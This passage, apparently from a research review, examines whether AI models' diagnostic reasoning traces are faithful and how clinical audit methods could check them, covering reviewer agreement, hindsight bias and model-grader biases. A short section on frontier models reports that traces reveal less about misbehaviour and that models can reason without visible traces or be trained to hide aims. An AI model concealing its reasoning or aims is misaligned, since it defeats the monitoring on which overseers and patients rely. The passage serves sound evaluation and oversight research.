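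The traces from OncoRounds, the blood cancer benchmark, would be better for testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision. In GPT-OSS 20B's trace for the woman with lymphoma, a researcher could replace the assumption that she had the ordinary form of the disease with a plan to order the missing genetic test. If the model then ordered the test, that would be good evidence that the written assumption helped cause the omission.

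Barez and colleagues also consider whether it is unfair to expect more of models than of people, who rationalise too. They answer that human explanations can be checked against other evidence, that training can teach models to hide their aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person. The first point is weaker in medicine than it sounds, because although a chart can confirm that a doctor ordered an ECG, Harries's results suggest that what doctors look at is a poor guide to what influences them.

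Medical researchers often assume traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found 35 about medical AI. In 14 of those, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of how the model worked.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of the medical evidence comes from small or old models. The 11 models behind the 72.9% figure had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and even GPT-5 is more than a year old. Some of the newest models are also harder for outsiders to examine. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit their traces by default.

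The developers have mostly studied a related property, monitorability, which is how well someone reading the trace can detect misbehaviour. This is less demanding than faithfulness because a trace can omit a lot and still reveal misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, but changes in training might weaken this advantage. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's later Astra model, quotes the company's own finding that Astra's traces reveal less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

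One reason may be that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Wang and others at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, November 2026). The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

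These findings weaken the argument that a trace must reflect the real reasoning whenever the problem is hard. An older model might have needed to write out the difference in blood pressure between a patient's arms before it could recognise a torn aorta. If a newer model can recognise it without writing anything, the difficulty of the case no longer shows that the trace produced the diagnosis. However, the findings concern monitoring and general problem-solving, so they don't establish how faithful the newest models' medical traces are.

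## Can reviewers agree on what went wrong in a line of reasoning?

Perturbation tests take a lot of work, so most researchers looking for faulty reasoning instead have a person or a model read the trace and label the faults. Every count of anchoring or premature closure in traces depends on these labels. The counts mean little if a second reviewer would have chosen different labels, or if reviewers found the faults only because they knew the diagnosis was wrong.

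### How kappa measures agreement

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 traces and flag those that show premature closure.

| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| First reviewer does not | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

They agree on 85 traces, which sounds good, but 80 of those are traces that neither of them flagged. Two reviewers who flagged 12 and 13 traces at random would also agree most of the time. They would both flag a trace in 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6% of cases and both pass it in 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6%, so chance alone would produce 78.1% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

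$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.31$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers often call values above about 0.6 "substantial", though that is only a convention. In this example, at least one reviewer flagged 20 of the traces, but both flagged only five of them. The kappa of 0.31 reflects this better than the raw agreement of 85% does.

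Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. If the reviewers had disagreed on the same 15 traces but had both flagged 42 of the others, raw agreement would still be 85% and kappa would be 0.70. Labelled faults in traces tend to be rare, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that reviewers recognise the same faults.

### Doctors who know how the case ended

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether doctors can agree on which biases are present in a case. Thirty-seven physicians each read eight ambiguous accounts of a doctor diagnosing a patient and chose the biases they saw from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an error in the other half. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew the common biases better than most doctors.

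The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when a case's ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after an apparent error. Their agreement on whether a particular bias was present was hardly better than chance, with kappa ranging from 0.000 to 0.044. Jonathan Sherbino's post *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109* adds that 8% saw a diagnostic error when the outcome fitted the doctor's diagnosis, compared with 60% when it did not.

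Hindsight bias, judging earlier reasoning more harshly because of a known bad outcome, therefore shifted the physicians' judgments in the same direction, even though they couldn't agree on which biases they saw. Some of their disagreement may have been about names. If one physician wrote "anchoring" and another "premature closure" for the same lapse, kappa would count two disagreements. In an ambiguous case, a bad outcome does make it somewhat more likely that the doctor overlooked something, but that can hardly justify finding twice as many biases.

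The study was small, and only 37 of the 71 eligible physicians took part. Two of its authors, Geoff Norman and Sherbino, have argued elsewhere that bias is an overrated explanation for diagnostic error. A larger experiment by other researchers found that outcomes had a similar effect, though on ratings of care and not on named biases. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, had 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judge the care in four written cases. Software randomly assigned each doctor to read about a good outcome, a bad one or none. The table shows how many considered the care adequate in three of the cases.

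| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Bad outcomes also changed what doctors thought had been foreseeable. Doctors who read that the patient with abdominal pain did badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, while those who read no outcome put it at 15%. The chest pain case, where care was poor, suggests that a good outcome can also make reviewers too lenient.

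### Why labelling only the failures misleads

Suppose a researcher collects 100 traces that ended in a wrong diagnosis and asks reviewers who know the diagnoses were wrong to label the biases. If the reviewers behave like the physicians in the 2017 study, they will report about 345 biases. They would have reported about 175 in the same traces if they had believed the diagnoses were right. The total of 345 would therefore not be evidence that the reasoning in these traces was worse than in any others, because the baseline and the effect of hindsight would account for all of it.

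Adding traces that reached the correct answer won't solve this if reviewers know which ones they are. Reviewers could find twice as many biases in the failed traces even if the reasoning was equally good in both groups. This problem affects both the 2005 study of 100 errors by internists and the later analysis of seven wrong answers from DeepSeek R1.

Traces that reach correct answers need labelling too, because they also contain errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in models' traces depend on one another, reports that 79.6% of errors had no connection to the final answer. This happened especially when a model explored a direction and then abandoned it. Another 6.0% of errors were connected to a final answer that was still correct. A researcher who read only the traces with wrong answers could easily blame a wrong answer on a kind of error that is just as common when the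 answer is correct.

Hindsight can also enter a case before any reviewer reads it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared different descriptions of the same emergency admissions. Four models picked the right diagnostic category out of 50 for 25.4% of patients when they read information from triage and the earlier medical history. They were right for 39.7% when they read benchmark-style summaries and 45.3% when they read the histories in discharge notes, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diseases did not narrow the gap.

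Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the records lacked the history a doctor would have taken on arrival, and some of the extra detail may have been available at the time. They did not study reviewers, but their result suggests a risk in judging traces. A case written by someone who knows the answer may make the decisive finding stand out, and a model that overlooks it will then seem more careless than a doctor who overlooked it on a busy ward.

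### Who labelled the OncoRounds traces?

In OncoRounds, the blood cancer test, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the faults in each trace and scored it on the R-IDEA rubric in the same pass. Braitsch and colleagues had it judge each fault by the information the model had at the time, not by the complete case, which is a sensible precaution against hindsight. They also write that the grader received "the clinical scenario and scoring". "Scoring" could mean the marks for the answers, which would have shown the grader which answers were wrong, or it could mean the rubric, in which case the grader may not have had that information.

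One author reviewed a random sample of 50 of the 1,008 entries to verify the scoring, but the paper reports no agreement figure. The sample was also too small to test the fault labels. Since the grader found faults in 8.8% of entries, only four or five of the 50 would have a fault, and there were eight possible types. A reviewer who found no faults would have agreed with the grader on about 91% of entries, with a kappa of 0.

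The paper does report a kappa of 0.804, but for a different grader, GPT-5 Mini, and a different task. It measures how closely GPT-5 Mini's marks for diagnoses, alternatives and treatments matched those of the haematologist who wrote the cases, across 1,007 items. The calculation also gave partial credit when the two marks were close, such as "partly correct" and "correct". Good agreement on whether an answer matches a reference diagnosis is no reason to trust a label such as "search satisficing".

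Claude Opus 4.6 also graded its own traces and those of other Claude models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model graders, warns that a grader can inflate the scores of models from its own family because it shares their blind spots. Two of the three models with the lowest fault rate were Claude models. The third, GLM 5, comes from another developer, so the ranking could have arisen without this bias. Having a grader from another family label the same traces would show whether the bias affected the ranking.

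### Can a rubric produce agreement?

The strongest evidence that people can agree on named biases comes from Kenaston and colleagues' study of GPT-4's reasoning about two sets of cancer notes. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 across both sets of notes and all three levels of the study's error classification. The most detailed level includes anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure.

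Most responses had no error, but agreement about which ones were fine can't fully explain the annotators' overall agreement. Assuming the kappa for the most detailed level covers all responses, as the paper indicates, a rough calculation shows that the annotators must have given the same label to at least three-quarters of the errors.

The method probably explains the difference from the 2017 study. The physicians in that study chose from a list of overlapping biases. Kenaston and colleagues had their annotators look for the first point where the reasoning went wrong, then follow a rubric of questions, such as whether an inaccurate step was "due to emphasis on a single piece of information". They had refined the error categories on 150 responses, until 25 in a row produced no new type of error.

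This kind of agreement shows that people who have worked closely with a set of rules can apply them consistently. New annotators working from the written rubric might still choose different labels, and labels such as "confirmation bias" might not have their usual meaning.

Models did much worse with the same classification. Kenaston and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of GPT-4 and Gemini from the same period to label about 600 responses. Annotators had found an error in 120 of them. When the models worked through the classification level by level, they matched the annotators on 25% to 35% of the errors. Asking about each type of error separately raised this to between 28% and 44%. The models overlooked some of the remaining errors and noticed others but put them in the wrong category.

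Yet these graders agreed with the annotators on 76% to 83% of all responses, because they were usually right about the ones without errors. As in the invented example, agreement on the common, easy cases hides disagreement on the rare ones. Kenaston and colleagues conclude that models can screen for errors but that people should review what the models flag. Current graders are far more capable and may do better, but someone would need to repeat the comparison to find out.

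### What two physicians agreed on

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because the same two physicians answered several kinds of question about the same traces. They read 12 pairs of traces. In each pair, one trace came from a small model reasoning step by step, and the other summarised a discussion between several AI agents. The physicians did not know which was which, but they saw the correct diagnosis.

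| Question about the trace | Kappa, single model | Kappa, several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cite findings that are not in the case? | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Does it contain false medical information? | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Does it correctly identify the key findings, risk factors and diagnoses? | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Does it contain a critical failure, such as ruling out an emergency without cause? | 0.00 | 0.00 |

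The physicians agreed most on whether a trace contained invented findings, which they could check against the case. They agreed least on whether it covered the key findings, probably because they first had to decide which findings were key. Kappa is 0 in the last row even though the physicians gave the same answer for ten of the 12 traces in each group, which happens when one reviewer flags two traces and the other flags none. Critical failures were too rare in this sample to show whether the physicians could recognise them consistently.

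With 12 traces per group, all of these figures are imprecise. For invented findings, a single trace accounts for the difference between 0.75 and 1.00.

The physicians could also mark sentences as examples of anchoring, omission and other faults. You et al. count seven omissions, one needless investigation and 11 mistaken claims about causes, and describe all three types as "anchoring-related". They give no separate count for anchoring and no kappa for any of these labels. The agreement they measured therefore concerns broader judgements about the traces, and it is unknown whether the physicians would have marked the same sentences as anchoring.

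### When the question is at fault

A reviewer can also label a reasoning fault where the model made none. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, started with the 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 answered incorrectly. Before reading the reasoning, they looked up each question in the exam bank it came from. Fourteen were missing a figure needed to answer them, and 12 had ambiguities that the exam bank had since corrected. That left 37 confirmed failures.

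One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur and difficulty feeding. The expected answer is a deletion on chromosome 22. The exam bank's version now also mentions tetany (muscle spasms that can result from low calcium), which points to this deletion, but the MedQA version does not. A reviewer who trusted the answer key would have searched o1's reasoning for a faulty step, and the 2017 experiment suggests that most would have reported finding one.

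Liu and colleagues used the 37 failures to build a classification with four main categories. Two coders read the failures in batches of five, first separately and then together, and settled their differences by discussion. The paper reports no kappa. Reaching consensus can improve the categories, but it doesn't show how often the coders disagreed beforehand or whether other reviewers would sort the errors the same way.

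The count for a type of error can also depend heavily on how the classification defines its categories. Only one of o1's 37 errors is classed as premature closure, which is listed under treatment decisions. Another four are listed under diagnosis, in a category for starting treatment before finishing the necessary tests. In one of these, the model chose heparin for a patient whose brain had briefly lost part of its blood supply, when the next step should have been a scan of the blood vessels. Under Croskerry's definition, some or all of those four could also count as premature closure, which would raise o1's total from one to as many as five.

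Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification misses "silent failures", in which faulty reasoning happens to produce the right answer. Checking the questions first removed one source of false labels, but the coders still read only reasoning that led to wrong answers, and they knew the answers were wrong.

### Do model graders prefer fluent text?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether model graders show hindsight bias when they read medical traces. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides the closest evidence, reporting that model graders change their scores when they see an earlier score for the same work. The researchers tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. If knowing the outcome affects graders similarly, telling them to disregard it may not be enough.

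The evidence on fluency is better, although it comes from outside medicine. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge whether answers were correct, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The table covers 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, a small model that got only 23.2% of them right.

| Grader | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with reasoning |
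|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% | 54.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The reasoning made the two weaker graders more likely to believe wrong answers, whereas the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to find mistakes. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every grader became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also made the reasoning less fluent by inserting true but irrelevant facts, and nearly all the graders then rejected more answers. A grader may therefore penalise a trace for poor fluency even if every statement in it is true.

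Other studies have similar findings. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think", which reasoning models often produce, can sway a grader. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, graders of medical text also mistake polish for quality, and small changes to the prompt can make them stricter or more lenient. Letting the grader reason first seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), graders that reasoned first scored 83.5 for consistency when the researchers tried to mislead them with wordier answers, compared with 73.9 for graders that did not.

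A grader could find fewer faults in a medical trace just because it is well written. Strong models tend to write better, so some of the difference in fault rates between strong and weak models could come from this bias in the grader.

### Which labels can researchers count?

Reviewers are most likely to agree when they can settle a question by comparing the trace with a record. For the hypothetical patient with the torn aorta, they can check whether the model requested a CT scan and whether the trace mentions the difference in blood pressure between the arms. None of these studies measured agreement on omissions like these, but checking for them closely resembles checking for invented findings, which the two physicians did well. Researchers can reasonably count both omissions and invented findings now.

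Reviewers can count omissions only if someone has decided in advance which findings matter. Asking whether a trace covers "the key findings" leaves that decision to each reviewer, and the two physicians disagreed. If the researcher lists the findings after seeing which diagnoses were wrong, hindsight again biases the count by influencing which findings are listed. Labeling something an omission also describes only the text of the trace, not what led the model to its answer.

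Expert reviewers can probably count false medical statements, though agreement between the two physicians fell to a kappa of 0.47 for one group of traces. Models can help find these statements. Liu and colleagues had a physician check 100 claims that GPT-5-mini had flagged as invented or false, and the physician confirmed 96. They did not measure how many such claims the model missed, so a count based on its flags is a minimum.

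Reviewers can't yet reliably count named biases. To label the invented trace "anchoring", a reviewer has to decide that the model formed an early impression, that later evidence contradicted it, and that the model kept it because it came first. The same text could equally support "premature closure" or "confirmation bias". The high kappas from the cancer notes suggest that a detailed rubric might solve this. A fair test would give that rubric to reviewers who had no part in writing it, hide the final diagnoses from them, and include traces that reached the correct diagnosis.

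## Which audit methods from clinical quality research would work on AI traces?

Hospitals auditing a diagnosis have less to go on than a full trace because doctors write down little of their reasoning. Quality researchers have therefore built their methods around records, test orders and what later happened to the patient. Most of these methods don't require anyone to name a bias, which is an advantage because reviewers often disagree about which biases are present. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, recommend combining methods because each has gaps. An automatic search commonly picks out suspicious cases, which clinicians then review with a standard form.

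The table shows which of the three failures each method could plausibly detect in a model. Few researchers have tried these methods on AI, so the entries are based mainly on how the methods work in hospitals.

| Method | Settling too early | Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy | Stated reasons that reveal little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record review with Safer Dx | Yes, if a log shows what the model could have requested | No | No |
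| DEER taxonomy | Yes, including the step that failed | No | No |
| Electronic triggers | Finds cases to review | Finds confident answers that a doctor later changed | No |
| SPADE | Only as a rate of missed disease | Yes, for groups of patients | No |
| Blinded second reading | Finds doubtful answers | Partly | No |
| Standardised patients | Yes | Yes, with enough patients | Yes, with a planted hint |
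| Root cause analysis | Yes, one case at a time | No | Yes, if investigators rerun the case |

### Reviewing records with a standard form

The Revised Safer Dx instrument is a 13-item form for deciding whether a patient's record shows a diagnostic error. The first 12 items cover parts of the diagnostic process, such as the history, the physical findings and the list of possible diagnoses. The reviewer rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Rating these items prepares the reviewer for item 13, an overall judgement of whether the doctors missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis. The 12 ratings are not added up into a score.

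Marx and colleagues used this form to find the 52 patients with errors in their study of Swiss hospitals. Two internists independently read each of the 347 records in chronological order, starting with what the doctors knew at admission. A rating of 5 or more on item 13 counted as an error, and 3 or 4 as unsure.

The internists agreed on 299 records (86%), but neither had found an error in 279 of those, and both had found one in only 18. After discussion with senior colleagues, 32 of the 48 disputed records were classified as errors, so the reviewers had initially disagreed about roughly three-fifths of the errors in the study. Kappa was 0.43. Marx and colleagues also report 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, which tends to be higher than kappa when most records fall into one category. An auditor who published only the AC1 figure would make the review look far more dependable.

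*Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* reports a test of the instrument's original version on 389 records, a third of which contained a known error. Reviewers detected 71% of the errors and correctly cleared 90% of the other records. Errors are much rarer in ordinary records, so a larger share of the flagged records would be false alarms. That share would be about 44% at the Swiss error rate of 15%, and about 73% at a rate of 5%.

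For a model, the reviewer would read the case and the log of requests in order, then judge whether the model could have reached the right diagnosis with the information and tests available. The invented patient with the torn aorta is an easy example because his blood pressure readings were in the record and the model could have requested a CT scan. A chatbot that can't order tests needs a different standard, such as whether it asked the right questions and sent the patient to someone who could examine him.

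The form can't measure calibration or show which facts influenced the model. The method is also slow, and *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that it needs clinicians with the right expertise and can't cover large populations.

### Locating the step that failed

The Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy divides diagnosis into seven stages: access to care, history, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral and follow-up. Reviewers mark every point where something went wrong. Marx and colleagues found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error.

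One of their patients had become confused over two weeks, and an earlier brain scan had suggested vascular dementia. The morning after admission, a physiotherapy session brought on episodes of freezing and twitching. As the patient got worse, the doctors repeated the scan and tested the spinal fluid, and only then arranged an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It pointed to epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on medication. The reviewers recorded that the doctors had given too little weight to the history and physical findings and too much to a competing diagnosis, and had been late to consider epilepsy and to order a needed test.

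A reviewer who had to choose a bias might have called this anchoring or premature closure. The DEER entries are more useful because they separate the late test, which anyone can verify, from the judgements about weight. In GPT-OSS 20B's trace for the woman with lymphoma, they would show that the model thought of the dangerous form of the disease but went wrong in ordering the test for it.

Finding out which faults matter requires comparing failed cases with successful ones. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* made this comparison among patients investigated for COVID-19. Faults related to COVID-19, such as misreading a test for it, occurred in 29.5% of patients with a diagnostic error and 9.2% of those without.

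When the researchers adjusted for all types of fault together, only problems with clinical assessment remained significantly associated with errors. They estimated that removing these problems could eliminate 79% of the errors, but the estimate is imprecise, with a range of 56% to 102% (more than 100% is impossible). It is also somewhat circular, because reviewers who judge a diagnosis wrong are likely to fault the assessment too.

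### Searching for warning signs

An electronic trigger is a rule that searches health records for events that often follow a missed diagnosis. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* (2025), Mahajan, White and colleagues applied three triggers to 2019 visits at five US children's emergency departments.

| Trigger | Records reviewed | Missed opportunities found |
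|---|---|---|
| Return within 10 days, followed by admission | 1,996 | 60 (3.0%) |
| Move to intensive care within 24 hours of admission | 829 | 16 (1.9%) |
| Death within 24 hours | 112 | 0 |

Reviewers dismissed 2,786 of these 2,937 records after a quick look and applied the Revised Safer Dx instrument to the other 151. Seventy-six of those contained a missed opportunity, and more than half of the missed opportunities had harmed the child. The triggers therefore saved a lot of detailed reading, although 97% of the records they flagged were false alarms.

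With more specific triggers, a larger share of the flagged records contain errors. *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* reports that reviewers confirmed an error in 48% of the records flagged by a dizziness trigger and 30% of those flagged by an abdominal pain trigger. An algorithm trained to predict the reviewers' verdicts raised these figures to 92% and 93%. But the two samples had only 82 and 104 records, and such an algorithm would also learn any hindsight bias in the verdicts. Neither study shows how many errors the triggers missed, which would require reviewing a sample of records that no trigger flagged.

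Triggers would be easy to run on a model's logs. One trigger could find every case in which the model gave a diagnosis without requesting an available test that guidelines call for. Another could find answers that a doctor later changed although the model had given them at least 90% confidence. The first could raise an alarm before the patient came to harm, whereas a trigger based on a return visit or a death comes too late for that patient. A reviewer would need to check the cases found by both, since a model can skip a test for good reasons and a doctor can wrongly change a correct answer.

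### Linking a first diagnosis to a later disease

SPADE, or Symptom–Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error, uses large databases such as insurance claims to estimate how often doctors miss a particular disease. In an editorial on the method, Dhaliwal (2018) observed that earlier research had mostly examined individual lapses and offered few ways to measure a whole institution's diagnostic performance.

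The method relies on diseases that can start with a mild symptom and soon become serious. For example, a small stroke can cause dizziness. If doctors send patients home with "harmless dizziness" and those patients have more strokes over the next few days than expected, some of them were probably already having a stroke at the first visit.

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) used this idea in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, before it became known as SPADE. They checked 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states for an emergency visit in the previous 30 days after which the patient had gone home. In 12.7% of the admissions, the patient had made such a visit and received a diagnosis unrelated to stroke, which the researchers called a potential miss. In 1.2%, the diagnosis had been headache or dizziness, which they called a probable miss.

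The true rate could lie anywhere in that tenfold range, but a comparison with other symptoms adds evidence that many of the probable misses were real. Back pain and abdominal pain are rarely signs of a stroke, and visits for them were spread evenly over the 30 days before the stroke admission. Visits for dizziness and headaches were concentrated in the last few days, as expected if the stroke had already begun.

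A health service could do the same for a model that had reassured thousands of dizzy patients. If the model had also estimated each patient's probability of stroke, researchers could compare the average estimate with the share of patients who had a stroke soon afterwards. This would be a rare test of calibration against patient outcomes instead of an answer key, though some of the strokes would have begun after the consultation.

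SPADE can't explain any individual case. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show whether a doctor made a mistake or could have prevented the misdiagnosis. The method also misses diseases that progress slowly or harm patients without sending them to hospital. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* suggests using SPADE to filter possible errors found by triggers. Its symptom–disease pairs would remove cases where the earlier symptom could not plausibly have come from the later disease, and AI tools would then examine the rest.

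### Asking for a second reading

In breast cancer screening, two readers often examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied whether it matters if the second reader can see the first reader's decision. The data covered 1,119,191 women in England, and the second reader was blinded for about a third of them.

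Blinded and unblinded second readers differed when the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests. For women at their first screening, second readers who could see that decision also chose recall 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for blinded readers. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second did so about 2.3% of the time either way. Blinded reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls overall and no clear change in the number of cancers found. The comparison was not randomised, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, so some of the difference in recalls is probably due to differences between screening centres.

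To audit a model this way, a doctor or a different model would commit to a diagnosis of the same case before seeing the first model's answer or trace. Otherwise, a fluent trace could sway the second reader at least as much as a colleague's decision does.

Disagreement shows that a case deserves attention, but not who is right or whether the model settled too early. It is also a poor measure of how much the difference matters. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* includes a study in which second readers disagreed with 17% of abdominal CT reports, but treatment changed in only 3% of cases. Two models trained on similar text may also agree because they made the same mistake. A doctor is a more independent second reader than a model from the same developer, but is slower and more expensive.

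### Sending in a standardised patient

A standardised patient is a person trained to present the same illness in the same way to many doctors. The researcher knows the right diagnosis in advance and can compare the doctor's questions with a checklist. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports 97 visits to rural Chinese clinics by standardised patients with signs of diabetes. On average, the doctors completed 17% of the recommended questions and examinations and 30% of the essential ones. They identified diabetes in 80% of visits but treated it correctly in 34%. An audit that counted only correct diagnoses would have missed most of the skipped questions, skipped examinations and incorrect treatment.

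The method suits models well because the script fixes the correct diagnosis, which lets researchers measure calibration over many patients. The chat log also contains every question the model asked. Researchers can test for unstated influences too. For example, the patient could mention in half of the conversations that a relative suspects a heart attack. Researchers could then compare the diagnoses between the two halves and check whether the model's explanations mention the relative.

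*Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care* describes an early test of GPT-3.5, in August 2023, in which standardised patients presented nine diseases three times each. The model's first diagnosis was right in 18 of the 27 conversations, and its performance varied when a patient presented the same disease again. The model is obsolete, but the variation shows why one conversation per disease isn't enough.

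Researchers can replace the actor with another AI model, which is much cheaper, but the results may not apply to real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared real people and simulated users consulting the same models about the same medical scenarios. The simulated users did better on average, and their results varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted how well real people did. A model that questions a simulated patient thoroughly may therefore fail with a real one who forgets, misunderstands or leaves things out.

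### Investigating a single failure

In a root cause analysis, a team investigates one serious event to find what contributed to it. Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to diagnostic errors in *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*. Their team includes the clinicians involved, which traditional teams seldom do, and it at least interviews the patient or family. It starts immediately, sooner than the usual 72 hours, because people soon forget what else was happening. Interviewers ask what the doctor first considered, whether anything else came to mind and how certain the doctor felt.

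The team then uses DEER to find the steps that failed and sorts the causes into four groups: the clinician's reasoning, the patient and family, the setting, and the details of the case. Graber and colleagues recommend analysing successful diagnoses the same way. They also say that a hospital should consider the doctor's decisions, not the patient's outcome, when deciding whether to treat a case as a disciplinary matter.

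*Common contributing factors of diagnostic error* (Hooftman, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 109 investigations of serious events from 31 Dutch hospitals. Failures were most common in testing, assessment and follow-up. Human error was the most common type of cause, particularly in communicating results, planning and carrying out tasks, and knowledge. Follow-up failures often involved badly designed record software or missing protocols. The sample covers only serious events, and the researchers asked each hospital to send four reports, so the proportions may not apply to diagnostic errors in general.

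The interview transfers worst to a model, because an explanation requested afterwards may have nothing to do with the original omission. But the investigator can rerun the case with the original input and settings and directly test a suspected cause, such as the referral letter.

Auditors should look for causes in the setting as carefully with models as with doctors. In OncoRounds, the prompt for the last round seems to have led some models to act as if they could no longer request information, and a software problem kept one model from getting bone marrow results. A team that labeled these failures "premature closure" or "search satisficing" and looked no further would try to fix the model's reasoning instead of the prompt or the software.

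### What is easier with a model, and what is harder

An auditor can run a model on the invented patient's case 100 times, but a hospital can't repeat a real patient's diagnosis from the start. If the model skips the CT scan in 30 runs, the auditor can compare the diagnoses in those runs with the diagnoses in the other 70. Every run uses the same case, so a difference between the two groups can't be due to one having harder cases. In the Dutch study of breathless patients, it could be.

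An auditor can also change one finding in a case at a time. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a test with 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about at least one. The pairs test whether the detail affects the model's answer, regardless of what the model writes about it in the trace.

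The third advantage is that software can record every request a model makes and every result it receives. Doctors sometimes carry out a step without writing it down, as some in the Dutch study said they had. With such logs, an auditor doesn't have to guess whether a test was forgotten or just left out of the notes.

When the trace is hidden, an auditor can still check what the model requested, change the case and follow the patient. But the auditor can't tell whether the model considered a disease it never mentioned in its answer.

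Version changes are a bigger problem for slow methods. Suppose 2 in 1,000 of the dizzy patients a model reassures have a stroke within 30 days. An auditor would need 10,000 such patients to observe about 20 strokes, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Every log should therefore include the version, prompt and settings, and the developer should keep old versions available. Otherwise, investigators could end up rerunning a case on a different model from the one that made the error.

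Follow-up may be the hardest part of auditing AI traces. A hospital can check a patient's chart for a later diagnosis, although patients sometimes go elsewhere. The company behind a public chatbot usually can't, because nothing links the conversation to a health record. Auditors can count the questions the chatbot failed to ask and the unsafe advice it gave, but they can rarely establish how many users had a disease it overlooked.

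### An invented audit of 1,000 traces

Suppose a hospital group knows the final diagnoses for 1,000 past cases and runs a model on them. The model gets 100 wrong. Reviewers read all the traces without knowing which answers were right, and mark those in which the model settled on a diagnosis too early.

| | Wrong diagnosis | Right diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed early | 40 | 180 | 220 |
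| Did not close early | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

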